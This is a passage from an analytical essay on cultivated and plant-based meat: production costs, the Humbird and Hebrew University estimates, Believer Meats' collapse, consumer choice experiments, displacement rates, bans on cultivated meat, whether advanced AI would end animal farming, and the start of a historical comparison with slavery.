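The liquid in the tank, called the growth medium, contains sugar, amino acids, fats, salts, vitamins and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide. Laboratories traditionally added fetal bovine serum, which slaughterhouses collect from the blood of unborn calves when they kill pregnant cows. Serum works for almost any cell, but it is expensive, varies from batch to batch, and undermines the claim that the meat spares animals. Most companies now use serum-free medium with growth factors made by microbes.

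Sugar is cheap, at about $0.26 a kilogram. Amino acids, from which cells build protein, cost far more. Humbird fitted a curve to market prices:

price in dollars per kilogram = 4,467 × V^−0.563

Here V is annual production of the amino acid in tonnes. At 100 tonnes a year the price is about $334 a kilogram, and at 10,000 tonnes about $25. A large cultivated meat industry would therefore pay much less per kilogram for its amino acids, but companies have to pay the higher prices until production grows.

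The Good Food Institute's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* replies that Humbird priced ingredients too high. It cites early data from the feed company Nutreco, which suggest that cells grow just as well on food-grade amino acids as on pharmaceutical-grade ones, and argues that growth factors need not meet drug standards either. Amino acids matter much more to the total, since growth factors add only $3 to $4 to the cost of a kilogram of cells in Humbird's estimates. Humbird himself considered a cheaper source of amino acids. If manufacturers could feed cells on soy protein broken down with enzymes, priced at $2 a kilogram, his total would fall by almost $16, to $22 per kilogram of cells. In 2021, however, nobody made a version that could completely replace the purified amino acids.

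The cost of medium for a kilogram of meat is the litres used multiplied by the price per litre. A new medium from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem costs $0.63 a litre, 80% less than conventional formulations, which must therefore cost about $3.15. The saving comes partly from replacing albumin, a blood protein, with a plant-based thickener and a modified sugar.

| Cells per litre of medium | Litres per kilogram of cells | Cost at $3.15 a litre | Cost at $0.63 a litre |
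|---|---|---|---|
| 7 g (ordinary cells) | 143 | $450 | $90 |
| 50 g | 20 | $63 | $12.60 |
| 110 g (Humbird's improved cells) | 9.1 | $29 | $5.70 |

So even a cheap medium is too expensive when the cells are sparse. The calculation understates the cost of dense cultures, however, because a litre that feeds more cells needs more nutrients and so costs more. On Humbird's assumptions, a kilogram of wet cells contains about 210 grams of protein, so at 110 grams of cells per litre, each litre has to supply roughly 23 grams of amino acids. A standard laboratory medium contains only a gram or two.

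### Sterility and capital

Bacteria can double every half hour in warm, sugary liquid, so a single bacterium that gets into the tank can double 48 times in the day an animal cell takes to double once. The company then has to throw the batch away. To keep out bacteria and viruses, the tanks need sterile pipes and valves, polished surfaces that steam can clean, and a clean room around them.

In Humbird's analysis, a bare 20,000-litre tank with its stirrer costs about $330,000, and fittings and installation bring it to $1.5 million. A tank one-twentieth the size costs $774,000 installed, so companies want large ones. The fed-batch factory in his analysis has 24 of the large tanks, produces 6,800 tonnes of cells a year and costs $328 million to build. Building, maintaining and insuring it adds about $12 to the cost of each kilogram.

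Companies would need about 550 such factories, costing about $180 billion in total, to supply 1% of the 374 million tonnes of meat the world produced in 2024. This estimate is rough because FAO's production figure is based on carcass weight, which includes bones.

### From cell paste to food

At the end of a batch, a centrifuge separates the cells from the liquid and leaves a wet paste. To give the product the texture of meat, the company must also get the cells to mature into muscle or fat. The FDA describes this as a separate step with its own nutrients and growth factors. Muscle cells stop multiplying when they mature, so this step has to come after the cells have multiplied.

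Cells in a paste do not line up into fibres. To make something like a fillet, a company has to grow them on a scaffold, an edible structure that they can cling to, made for instance of plant protein. Thick pieces are much harder to grow because oxygen reaches only the cells within a fraction of a millimetre of the liquid. In an animal, blood vessels carry oxygen to the deeper cells. Max Jamilly, who runs Hoxton Farms, a London company that grows pork fat, said that the technology can make "better sausages, not brand new premium steaks", according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry*.

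Most companies therefore mix the cells with plant protein. The Defender reports that the newest chicken from Upside Foods is only 10% cultivated meat, and Focal Points' *Bill Gates-Backed LAB-GROWN MEAT Officially Enters MASS PRODUCTION in America* lists soy protein and pea fibre among the other ingredients. Both accounts are hostile to cultivated meat.

Blending makes price claims hard to interpret, because a product can match the price of chicken even if its cultivated cells are expensive. Upside says its product will cost about the same as organic chicken, which sells for roughly $6.20 a pound, or $13.70 a kilogram. If the plant ingredients cost $3 a kilogram, an invented figure, the cells in a 10% blend could cost $110 a kilogram and the ingredients would still total only $13.70 a kilogram.

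Making cultivated meat still involves some animals. Companies need a tissue sample to start, and more samples later if their cells are not immortal. Some laboratories still use fetal serum in research, enzymes from pig pancreas to detach cells, or gelatine scaffolds made from animal skin and bone, although substitutes exist for all three. European guidance for new foods also calls for a 90-day feeding study in rodents unless the company can justify omitting it. A factory with an immortal cell line and an animal-free medium would use almost no animals compared with a chicken farm.

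### Two estimates of the cost

Humbird estimated that bulk cells, before any processing, would cost $37 a kilogram from the fed-batch factory and $51 from the perfusion factory. He thought that cells would have to cost no more than about $25 a kilogram to displace a measurable amount of meat, and that a product made entirely of cells at that cost would still sell for at least $50 a kilogram. Even if output rose to 100 million tonnes a year, the fed-batch cost would level off at about $16 a kilogram. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, paid for the analysis. It also funds work on farm animal welfare, so it had reason to hope for lower estimates.

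Three years later, in *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken* (2024), Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues calculated a much lower figure of $6.20 a pound for chicken made in a factory with 50,000 litres of tanks. Green Queen's *Cultivated Chicken for $6 Per Pound?* gives the factory's projected output as 2.14 million kilograms a year. Yaakov Nahmias led the team at the Hebrew University, and he had founded the company Believer Meats, according to Food Manufacture's *Cultivated meat 'breakthrough' addresses scalability challenges* (2024). The team based its calculation on an experiment in which it grew chicken cells using a form of perfusion called tangential flow filtration. Liquid runs along the surface of the filter instead of straight into it, so cells are less likely to clog it. The team harvested cells daily for 20 days and reached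 130 billion cells, or about 430 grams, per litre.

| | Humbird, fed-batch | Humbird, perfusion | Pasitka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Simulated, with improved metabolism | Simulated, with improved metabolism | Real chicken cells, in a laboratory |
| Highest density | 110 g per litre | 195 g per litre | About 430 g per litre |
| Total tank volume | 649,000 litres | 197,000 litres | 50,000 litres |
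| Output per year | 6,800 tonnes | 6,900 tonnes | 2,140 tonnes |
| Output per litre of tank per year | 10 kg | 35 kg | 43 kg |
| Cost per kilogram | $37 | $51 | $13.70 |

The chicken cells grew to a higher density than Humbird thought practical. He expected a culture to thicken sharply once cells took up a quarter of its volume, which he put at 258 grams per litre. But the density explains little of the gap in cost, because the output per litre of tank is only about a fifth higher than in his perfusion factory. Most of the gap must come from the prices of nutrients and equipment. In his factory, nutrients cost $21 a kilogram and capital $23, each more than the total cost that Pasitka and colleagues calculated. He also assumed each tank would need 20 new filters a year at $16,000 apiece, whereas they proposed a cheaper filter design.

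Even at $0.63 a litre, the medium could use up most of the budget if it had to be changed often. A litre of tank that produces 43 kilograms of cells a year yields about 117 grams a day. If the medium were replaced once a day, the factory would use 8.5 litres for each kilogram of cells, at a cost of $5.40. Two changes a day would cost $10.80 per kilogram, leaving under $3 for the building, tanks, labour and power. With one change a day, each litre would have to contain about 25 grams of amino acids, which would be hard to supply for $0.63 unless amino acids became very cheap.

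Pasitka and colleagues showed that chicken cells can grow at high density without animal ingredients, which Humbird had doubted would be easy. They did not show what it costs to run a large sterile factory, and they acknowledged that other variables would affect the market price. Organic chicken is also an easier price to match than ordinary boneless breast, which sells for about $4 a pound in American shops. By Friedrich's definition, a product at $6.20 would have reached price parity only for people who already pay extra.

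### What happened to Believer Meats

Nahmias founded the company in 2018 as Future Meat. Il Fatto Alimentare's *Carne coltivata*, an Italian account of the company's collapse, says that Future Meat raised $347 million in a single round in December 2021, led by the grain trader ADM, with investors including the meat company Tyson Foods. The company said at the time that it could make chicken breast for $7.70 a pound. A year later it chose Wilson, North Carolina, for a factory that was to cost $123 million and make 12,000 tonnes a year.

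In June 2023, all the approved companies in the United States together made a few hundred kilograms a week, about a thousandth of what Believer planned. Believer's factory budget also came to only about $10 for each kilogram of yearly output, compared with about $48 for Humbird's fed-batch factory. Some of that gap might come from counting plant ingredients in the 12,000 tonnes.

In late 2025 Believer could not find $22 million to pay a creditor. It stopped work and filed for insolvency in Israel, and its American factory has been in receivership since February 2026. The factory had not started production, according to The Defender, which puts the debt at more than $200 million. Il Fatto Alimentare reports that the American subsidiary owed most of that debt to its parent company.

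The bankruptcy does not refute the 2024 calculation, because nobody ever ran the process in a factory of that size. But Nahmias's company, which had better access to the method than anyone else and about $387 million from investors, could not reach that scale.

### The industry at the end of 2026

Singapore approved the first cultivated meat, chicken from the American company GOOD Meat, in 2020. The United States allowed chicken from Upside Foods and GOOD Meat in June 2023, and pork fat and salmon from other companies in 2025. Israel approved cultivated beef in January 2024, and Australia approved quail in 2025. Singapore cleared duck cells from the French company Parima in April 2026 and beef from Israel's Aleph Farms in August 2026. Food Ingredients First's *BeneMeat warns UK–EU trade deal could put wider biotech ambitions at risk* reports that Aleph expects to start production in the first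 half of 2027.

Britain has approved cultivated meat only for pets. Meatly's chicken cells are already on sale there, and Ivy Farm announced approval for its Wagyu beef in November 2026. Britain is also considering an application from the Czech company BeneMeat to sell its product for people to eat. The European Union has approved none for people, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) may publish its first opinion on cultivated animal cells, those of Parima's duck, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest*. Even if the opinion is favourable, the European Commission and the member states must authorise the duck before it can be sold. Some governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and several American states, have banned cultivated meat.

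There is no public figure for how many tonnes of cultivated meat are sold. Erin Somers, writing in the September 2026 issue of *Harper's Magazine*, found only one shop in the world that sold it, Huber's Butchery in Singapore, according to The Defender's summary. It stocks GOOD Meat's shredded chicken, which was only 3% chicken cells when it went on sale in 2024. Somers's count leaves out restaurants and pet food, but it still suggests that ordinary shoppers almost never come across cultivated meat.

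Companies describe their output more favourably. Nicolas Morin-Forest, Parima's chief executive, told a conference in Amsterdam in November 2026 that his company was now at "ton-scale at a price that makes sense", but Food Ingredients First's report gives no price. In April Parima and the Australian company Vow made more than two tonnes of "finished-product equivalent", a measure that may include other ingredients. Upside says it can make a million pounds of product a year. That is about 454 tonnes, as much meat as the world's farms produce in about 40 seconds. At 10% cultivated meat, Upside's product would contain about 45 tonnes of chicken cells.

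It is also unclear how much of that capacity Upside uses. The Defender reported that the new chicken was not yet for sale, but Focal Points said in late November that the company was supplying it to restaurants, universities and office cafeterias. Upside's tanks hold 20,000 litres, the size in Humbird's fed-batch estimate, so its costs would be the best available test of his figures if the company published them.

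Private investment in cultivated meat fell 95%, from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $75 million in 2025, according to the Good Food Institute. Investment in meat alternatives as a whole, including plant-based products, fell from more than $5 billion to $881 million over the same period, The Week reports. At the 2025 rate, investors would need about 2,400 years to pay for the 550 factories in the earlier calculation.

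The Dutch company Meatable closed within days of Believer. Meatable's former chief executive, Jeff Tripician, does not expect the remaining small companies to survive on their own and thinks they should sell themselves to meat companies. Parima was formed when the French company Gourmey bought another, Vital Meat. Some survivors share equipment or look for buyers who will pay more per kilogram than grocery shoppers do. Bluu Seafood, for example, hopes to sell a skin-care ingredient from its fish cells. Morin-Forest thinks investors were enthusiastic when the technology barely existed and gave up too early, as it began to work. He has an interest in saying so because he is raising money, but the growth in output from grams to tonnes is consistent with his view.

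### Forecasts of displacement

The cost of cultivated meat fell so fast at first that optimism was understandable. Fortune (2017) reported that the first burger, which the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented in 2013, had cost more than $300,000. Memphis Meats, later renamed Upside Foods, then cut the cost of its meat from $18,000 a pound in 2016 to $2,400 in 2017. Two more years at that pace would have taken it to about $43 a pound. But scientists working by hand with tiny, expensive batches of medium can save a great deal just by working on a larger scale, and those savings are of little use in predicting the price of amino acids and sterile tanks in a factory.

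In 2016 the company's founder, Uma Valeti, said he expected to sell pork, beef and chicken within a few years, and that most meat in shops would be cultivated within twenty, according to McGraw Center's *The Revolution That Died on Its Way to Dinner*. His company won approval for chicken in 2023 but has not sold pork or beef. The think tank RethinkX predicted that the food industry was close to its greatest disruption since people domesticated plants and animals 10,000 years ago. Somers recalls forecasts that demand for conventional meat would fall by as much as 70% by 2030. The consultancy CE Delft was more cautious, arguing in 2021 that companies could feasibly cut costs enough for a large industry by 2030, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cultured meat*.

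None of the forecasts for 2030 is now plausible. Even if Upside's whole capacity counted as cultivated meat, it would have to grow almost tenfold every year for four years to reach 1% of world meat output by the end of 2030. Valeti's twenty-year forecast runs to 2036. For half of all meat to be cultivated by then, the same capacity would have to grow more than 3.6-fold every year for ten years.

Friedrich prefers to measure progress from the start. In October 2016 Valeti flew to New York to give him and a friend half a chicken nugget each, a meal that Friedrich guesses cost about $15,000. In March 2025 more than 60 people in Washington, including members of Congress, ate a five-course dinner with cultivated pork meatballs and salmon. Companies can make far more than they could ten years ago. But a dinner for 60 needs only a few kilograms of meat, and the hosts did not have to sell it at the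 price of chicken.

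## Would cheap substitutes displace meat?

Suppose companies solved these problems and sold cultivated chicken for no more than ordinary chicken. Friedrich expects most people to switch once a substitute costs the same and tastes as good. Researchers have tested this by offering people such choices on a screen or a real menu, and in nearly all the tests most people kept choosing meat. Those who picked the substitute often chose it over a vegetarian meal, so sales of substitutes overstate the effect on animals. Eight American states and two European countries have also banned or suspended sales of cultivated meat, so shoppers there could not switch at any price.

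### Burgers at the same price

The most detailed test is Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk (2020), *Consumer preferences for farm-raised meat, lab-grown meat, and plant-based meat alternatives*. In the winter of 2018–19 they asked 1,830 American adults to imagine buying burger patties in a grocery store. Each person chose nine times among beef from cattle, a pea-protein patty, a plant patty flavoured with a meat-like protein made by yeast, lab-grown beef, and nothing. Prices varied between choices, from $2.99 to $10.49 a pound. The researchers then used the answers to estimate how many people would buy each patty if all four cost $5 a pound.

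| Choice at $5 a pound | Group given no information | Group told how each patty is made |
|---|---|---|
| Beef from cattle | 63% | about 65% |
| Pea-protein patty | 14% | 10% |
| Plant patty with yeast-made protein | 7% | 10% |
| Lab-grown beef | 4% | 7% |
| Nothing | about 12% | 8% |

Among people in the first group who bought something, 72% chose beef, 23% a plant patty and 5% lab-grown beef. Information about the products raised sales of the substitutes slightly, but the new buyers were mostly people who would otherwise have bought nothing. When a third group saw brand names, beef's share rose to 80%.

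Compared with buying nothing, the first group valued a pound of beef patties at $10.18 on average, pea patties at $4.16, and lab-grown beef at slightly less than zero. In the model of one buyer's choice, the gap of about $6 between beef and pea protein is q − m, the loss a buyer feels from switching minus the moral cost of harming the animal. With beef at $5 a pound, the average respondent would not have switched even if the pea patties had been free. Over a quarter of buyers still chose a substitute, because some people valued the substitutes much more than the average respondent did. But Van Loo and colleagues calculated that beef would keep most of the market even if the substitutes cost half as much.

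About 36% of the respondents supported a 10% tax on beef to protect animals and the environment. They chose beef less often than other respondents did, but it still made up 56% of their purchases. Like the Californians who voted against battery cages, many of them favoured a rule stricter than their own shopping habits.

The results for lab-grown beef are the least reliable, because in 2019 nobody could buy it and the name may have put people off. In a separate American experiment with chicken, Asioli and colleagues found that people disliked "lab-grown" more than "cultured" or "artificial", though they tended to reject the product under any name.

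Peter Slade found a similar pattern in a 2017 experiment in Canada. When every burger cost $4, 65% of people chose beef, 21% a plant burger and 11% a cultivated one. Slade told them that all the burgers tasted the same, but only 8% believed it. Even a company with a perfect copy of beef would have to convince people that it tasted the same.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Jacob Peacock's *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023), a review for the think tank Rethink Priorities, compares several experiments. In one, 11% of Swedish hamburger eaters chose a plant burger described as very like meat. In another survey, 45% of Swedes preferred meat made from plants, but that survey told people to assume equal taste, cost and nutrition, asked about the environment first, and did not let people choose neither.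 Across its 27 countries, 41% preferred the plant version, and in Mexico and Vietnam nearly two-thirds did. This survey is the best evidence for Friedrich's view, but people tend to eat more meat than they say they will. In one comparison that Peacock cites, 59% of the meals people chose in a questionnaire were meat-free, compared with 36% of the meals sold.

### What people buy

Some restaurants have sold plant-based meat at close to the price of meat. In 2019 Ikea's vegetarian hot dog cost no more than the ordinary one and made up about 8% of its hot dog sales. At 350 Burger King restaurants, the Impossible Burger, a soy burger containing a protein made by yeast, accounted for about 15% of burgers sold, although it usually cost slightly more. At Umami Burger, a small chain, its share was about 20%.

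Poor taste does not fully explain these shares. In a taste test of 175 Americans, the Impossible Burger ranked about level with beef among those who did not know which burger was which, and was the favourite among those who did. Novelty probably raised the early figures. In one sample of Burger King restaurants, daily sales of the Impossible Burger fell from 30 per restaurant to 20 in the weeks after its launch.

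Zachary Neuhofer and Jayson Lusk used store records to study American households' purchases from late 2018 to late 2020. About 20% of households bought plant-based meat at least once, but only 12% bought it more than once. About 86% of the buyers also bought ground meat. Plant-based meat buyers spent about 13% less on ground meat than other households did, but their spending on it did not fall after they first bought the substitute, so they probably already ate less meat.

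Sales have since been weak. Revenue at Beyond Meat, which makes the best-known pea-protein burger, fell from about $465 million in 2021 to about $326 million in 2024. In Britain, sales of meat alternatives stalled after 2022, except at the supermarket chain Lidl, according to Green Alliance's *Recipe for resilience* (2025). The same report found that 58% of people are trying to eat less meat. GFI Europe's *UK Understanding plant based category dynamics motivations and consumers* (2025) gives a lower figure, 41%, and adds that most people still regularly eat animal products.

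The British market may now be recovering. *Retailers Should 'Capture' Opportunity As Plant-Based Market Returns To Growth*, published by Plant Based News, an outlet that promotes plant-based eating, describes a report by the consultancy Systemiq that found renewed growth. According to Protein Production Technology's *UK retail plant-based protein sales could double by 2040, Systemiq report finds* (2026), Systemiq expects meat substitutes to cost the same as processed meat by 2028. In its most ambitious scenario, plant proteins grow from 14% of retail protein sales in 2025 to 29% in 2040. Even then, animal products would still have more than two-thirds of the market twelve years after the expected price parity.

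Market shares also depend on the unit of measurement. The Unjournal's *Plant-Based Meat · Market Evidence* gives plant-based meat 6% of the meat market by spending in 13 European countries in 2022, and 3.1% by quantity in Germany in 2024. A substitute that costs more per kilogram than meat has a larger share of spending than of quantity, and quantity matters more for animals.

### How much meat does a substitute replace?

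The displacement rate measures how much of a substitute is eaten in place of the animal product:

displacement rate = fall in the animal product caused by the substitute ÷ amount of the substitute eaten

Suppose a town eats 1,000 kilograms of meat a week. A plant-based product arrives, people eat 100 kilograms of it a week, and meat consumption falls to 970 kilograms. Over the same period, meat consumption in a similar town without the product rises to 1,010 kilograms. If the first town would have followed the same trend, the product reduced its meat consumption by 40 kilograms a week, so the displacement rate is 40%. The other 60 kilograms of the product replaced foods such as beans or cheese, or people ate them on top of their usual meals. Comparing only the first town's meat consumption before and after the product arrived would give a rate of 30%, because it leaves out the 10-kilogram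 rise expected without the product.

At that rate, halving the town's meat consumption would take 1,250 kilograms of the substitute a week, more than all the meat the town ate before. People wouldn't eat that much, so a substitute could end meat-eating only if each kilogram replaced more meat as the substitute spread. That could happen, because the first buyers include many people who eat little meat, and later buyers would have more meat to give up.

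Hannah Malan and colleagues ran a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published in 2022. One dining hall added ground "beef" from Impossible Foods, and two others served as controls. Almost all students had paid for the whole term, so every dish cost them the same. The university also advertised the new product and put carbon labels on the menu. Impossible dishes soon made up 11.4% of the main courses served in the hall. Peacock calculated the fall in beef's share of main courses in several ways, and dividing his figures gives the displacement rates.

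| Comparison | Impossible's share, in points | Fall in beef's share, in points | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hall, before and after | 11.4 | 3.3 | 29% |
| Against the hall next door | 11.4 | 4.0 | 35% |
| Against a more distant hall | 11.4 | 2.1 | 18% |
| Against both other halls | 11.4 | 3.2 | 28% |
| All three halls together, before and after | 5.0 | 0.3 | 6% |

The figure in the last row is so low partly because students could choose where to eat. The hall with the new dishes served 16,529 more meals than before, while the other two served fewer. Peacock suspects that students who liked vegetarian food came for the new dishes and some beef-eaters went to another hall. Across the three halls, the share of other vegetarian dishes fell by 2.6 points, much more than beef's share did. The true rate is uncertain, but none of these comparisons supports counting every Impossible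 dish as a beef dish avoided.

Price studies also find little displacement. One study of American grocery sales found that cheaper plant-based meat slightly reduced sales of chicken and slightly raised sales of beef and pork. Another found nearly the opposite. The largest effect in either study was for pork, whose sales would fall by about 1% if plant-based meat became 10% cheaper. But plant-based meat has such a small share of the market that its price could hardly have had a large effect on meat sales, so we can infer little from these figures about what would happen if a third of shoppers bought it.

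### Did chicken and fish replace beef?

Richard York, the sociologist who argued that petroleum did not save the whales, also studied whether eating more of one animal food leads people to eat less of others. His article *Troublesome Trends in Meat Consumption* summarises his 2021 study, which compared countries' consumption from 1961 to 2013. Over that period, world poultry consumption per person rose fivefold, and fish and shellfish consumption doubled. York found that neither increase had a noticeable effect on how much other meat people ate.

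York had earlier found that new energy sources mostly add to fossil fuel use instead of replacing it, with each unit of electricity from other sources displacing less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels. He sees the same pattern in meat. In the University of Oregon's *Study: Pushing chicken and fish doesn't cut into beef*, he says that producing more poultry and fish does not tend to reduce consumption of other meats. He thinks greater variety leads people to eat more meat overall.

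Chicken is an imperfect comparison for plant-based meat because its producers were selling a different food, not trying to copy beef. Rising incomes also increased demand for every kind of meat, so a study that doesn't fully account for income can miss displacement that did happen. Chicken may have displaced beef in the United States, where people ate about 94 pounds of beef each in 1976 and 57 pounds in 2018, while chicken became cheaper and more popular. Health concerns also turned people against beef, so chicken's lower price can't explain the whole decline.

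If chicken did replace beef in the United States, the change was worse for animals, because a steer yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken. For the same reason, a plant burger that displaces beef spares far fewer animals per kilogram than a cultivated nugget that displaces chicken.

### Does this evidence predict the future?

In his review, Peacock concludes that matching meat on price, taste and convenience probably would not lead most of today's consumers to switch to plant-based meat. Surveyed Americans rank taste and price near the top of their reasons for choosing food, but when one annual survey added trust in the brand to its list in 2019, people ranked it second, ahead of price. Peacock also cites research showing that many people are attached to meat and regard it as normal, natural and necessary for health.

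Peacock's critics replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. One argued that hardly anyone holds the belief in the strong form he attacks. Peacock (2023) answered with passages from the Good Food Institute and other groups, and with messages from readers who had believed it. He appears to be right that people hold it, since Friedrich expects the profit motive to complete the shift once substitutes reach parity.

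A commenter called jackva raised a more serious objection, that experiments on individuals run in 1995 would not have predicted the success of solar power, and ones run in 2000 would not have predicted that of electric cars. Jackva argued that once a technology becomes cheap and convenient, businesses build around it and social norms change, and that questionnaires cannot capture these changes. Peacock largely agreed that future consumers might behave differently, but replied that advocates had promised a rapid transition, and that nobody can make a strong case for any strategy over a period of 20 to 100 years.

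Comparing meat substitutes to solar power favours the optimists, because people cannot tell which kind of electricity lights a lamp, but they know which burger they ordered and many care. Cultivated meat could come closer to solar power than plant-based meat does, since its cells are animal cells, but the products on sale so far are mostly plant protein. The peer-reviewed version of the review, which Peacock (2025) announced on the forum, keeps his original conclusion, but its narrower title claims only that such products would not currently replace "the majority of meat consumption". The evidence supports that claim about the present but cannot settle what people will eat in 2050.

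### Bans on cultivated meat

Between 2024 and 2026, eight American states stopped companies from selling cultivated meat. More than a fifth of Americans live in those states.

| State | Year passed | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2024 | Ban on making, selling or distributing it |
| Alabama | 2024 | Ban on making, selling or distributing it |
| Mississippi | 2025 | Ban on making, selling or distributing it |
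| Montana | 2025 | Ban on making, selling or distributing it |
| Nebraska | 2025 | Ban on making, selling or distributing it |
| Indiana | 2025 | Ban on sale from July 2025 to June 2027, then special labels |
| Texas | 2025 | Ban on sale from September 2025 to September 2027 |
| South Dakota | 2026 | Five-year moratorium |

Violating Florida's ban on cultivated meat is a second-degree misdemeanour, and the state can revoke the permits of restaurants that serve it, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*. Upside Foods, which had federal approval to sell its chicken, sued the state in 2024. It argued that the federal Poultry Products Inspection Act overrides the ban because it stops states from adding their own rules on a poultry plant's ingredients, premises, facilities or operations.

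On 23 March 2026 the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court refused to suspend Florida's ban on lab-grown meat while the case continues. It reasoned that a state that forbids a product altogether is not regulating how a plant makes it, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Against Preemption Challenge* (2026). Judge Andrew Brasher compared Florida's law to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026) reports. In *Lab-Grown Meat Meets the Supremacy Clause*, the lawyer John Simpson sees growing agreement among appeals courts on the distinction between banning a product and regulating how it is made.

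Animal advocates helped create the precedents that now protect Florida's ban. They campaigned for California's ban on foie gras, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2017, and for state bans on slaughtering horses. If states can exclude a food because of how producers treat animals, they can also exclude one that spares animals.

The appeal did not cover Upside's other main argument, that Florida's ban violates the US Constitution by protecting the state's ranchers from competitors in other states. Upside and Wildtype, a company that makes cultivated salmon, made the same argument when they sued Texas in September 2025. An Austin sushi restaurant served Wildtype's salmon until Texas's ban took effect. This argument also faces a precedent that animal advocates welcomed. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California refuse pork from farms that keep sows in small crates, even though nearly all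 the farms affected were in other states. To win, the companies probably have to show that Florida and Texas meant to protect local producers, not just that the bans hurt businesses elsewhere.

Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in late 2023, with fines of €10,000 to €60,000, and Hungary passed a similar ban in 2025. Neither country had any cultivated meat on sale. Italy adopted its law before the European Commission had finished reviewing it, so courts may refuse to apply it.

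### Why people support or oppose the bans

Supporters of bans on cultivated meat want to protect ranching families. A successful substitute would reduce the value of their land, herds and skills, just as the tractor made harness makers' work less valuable. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed Florida's ban, he promised to invest in local farmers and ranchers and said "we will save our beef". He also described cultivated meat as part of a plan by a global elite to control what people eat. Italy's government and the country's main farmers' association, Coldiretti, said they were defending Italian food culture.

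Safety is the other common reason given for banning cultivated meat. Florida's agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, called the products "untested, synthetic" in Southeast AgNet's *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge* (2026). The FDA had reviewed Upside's chicken and accepted its safety case before Florida passed the law, so "untested" is wrong about that product. A supporter could fairly say that cultivated meat is too new for anyone to have eaten it for decades, but that would justify labels or a temporary moratorium better than a permanent ban.

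Some of the meat producers the bans are meant to protect oppose them. The Meat Institute, which represents American meat companies, urged DeSantis not to sign Florida's bill, and the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, the main lobby for beef producers, preferred strict labelling to bans. In Nebraska, whose governor owns one of the state's largest pig businesses, the rancher Dan Morgan said he was happy to let cultivated-meat companies compete with his beef. Ranchers like him trust their customers to prefer beef, and the burger experiments suggest they are right for now. They also have reason to fear that a state that can ban one meat because voters dislike it could ban theirs too.

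### What early bans show

The bans may show that producers expect cultivated meat to beat them, since nobody needs protection from a product that is certain to fail. But legislators also had little to lose by passing the bans. Hardly any voters had tasted cultivated meat, so banning it took nothing from most of them. The countries that voted to stop whaling after they had given it up were in a similar position. A ban on plant-based burgers, which millions of people already buy, would better test how far legislators would go.

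The bans also show that some people value raising and eating animals for its own sake. Friedrich plans to win over shoppers without appealing to ethics, but his opponents can still make cultivated meat a moral question. In the model, this attachment raises q for the people who feel it, and a lower price does not reduce it.

A cheap product can still overcome legal barriers. The United States taxed margarine from 1886 to protect dairy farmers, and many states forbade manufacturers to colour it yellow. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, and Wisconsin lifted its ban on yellow margarine in 1967. By then Americans were already eating more margarine than butter, and butter consumption per person had fallen by more than half since the 1930s. Shoppers bought margarine despite the laws because it was much cheaper, an advantage that cultivated meat doesn't have. Butter overtook margarine again in the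 2000s, after people began to worry about the fats in margarine.

### Would advanced AI end animal farming?

Some people think advanced AI will solve the problem of cost and make this history irrelevant. They argue that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would make farmed animals obsolete, as tractors did oxen. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the strongest version of this claim. It argues that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligent AI will transform the world beyond recognition, with molecular nanotechnology and minds that run on computers. On this view, there is no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming continues.

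AI could help scientists develop cells that produce less ammonia, cheaper growth media and better scaffolds, since all of these require searching through many possible designs. Companies would still have to build factories, buy amino acids and win approval from regulators, and bans like the one in Texas would remain. Those who expect AI to bring a complete transformation of society reply that robots would build the factories and that today's states and laws might not last. But if the future is that hard to predict, we have little reason to expect any particular outcome, including the end of animal farming.

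People could also keep eating animals for political, religious or sentimental reasons. Most of today's adults would still be alive ten years after such a transformation, with the tastes they grew up with. Governments might support farming for its own sake. The US Department of Agriculture already buys surplus meat to support farmers, and a future government could write such support into laws that are hard to change.

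If AI made people much richer, a substitute's low price would matter less. In the model's third example, the buyer switched to a substitute that cost $1.50 less than the meat. If that buyer becomes ten times richer and is willing to pay ten times as much both for taste (q) and for the animal's sake (m), q rises from 2 to 20 and m from 1 to 10, while the prices stay the same. The burden of switching rises to 18.50 and the burden of staying to 10, so the buyer goes back to meat.

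This result depends on the substitute tasting worse. If AI helped companies make a product that people liked better than meat, q would be negative, and people would switch more readily as they got richer. If people came to care more about animals than about the difference in taste, wealth would also speed the switch, because they could easily afford to act on that concern. Rich buyers who still prefer the taste of meat and care only a little about animals would keep buying meat even if the substitute were free.

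## Did slavery and child labour end because they stopped paying?

There are few clear examples of people giving up a use of animals that was still profitable. Slavery and child labour may be better examples, though historians also disagree about whether they declined because of moral change or obsolescence. The comparison is about how exploitation ends. It does not imply that enslaved people were like animals, a claim slaveholders made to justify owning them.

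### Shuttles and horse collars

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle calls a slave "a living possession" and a kind of instrument. In the translation that Classical Wisdom reprints, he writes that if a shuttle could weave by itself, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He was explaining what slaves were for, not predicting the future, and he took his examples of self-moving tools from myth. He also says that a slave helps a master to live, which is a different job from making cloth, so by his own account an automatic shuttle would have replaced only some slaves. Mill owners later ran power looms on cotton that slaves had picked.

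In 1931 Richard Lefebvre des Noëttes, a retired French cavalry officer, argued that a better harness had ended ancient slavery. He believed the Greek and Roman harness pressed on a horse's windpipe, so that horses could pull only light loads and people relied on slaves. The padded collar, which rests on the shoulders, spread through Europe in the Middle Ages and, in his view, removed the need for slaves.

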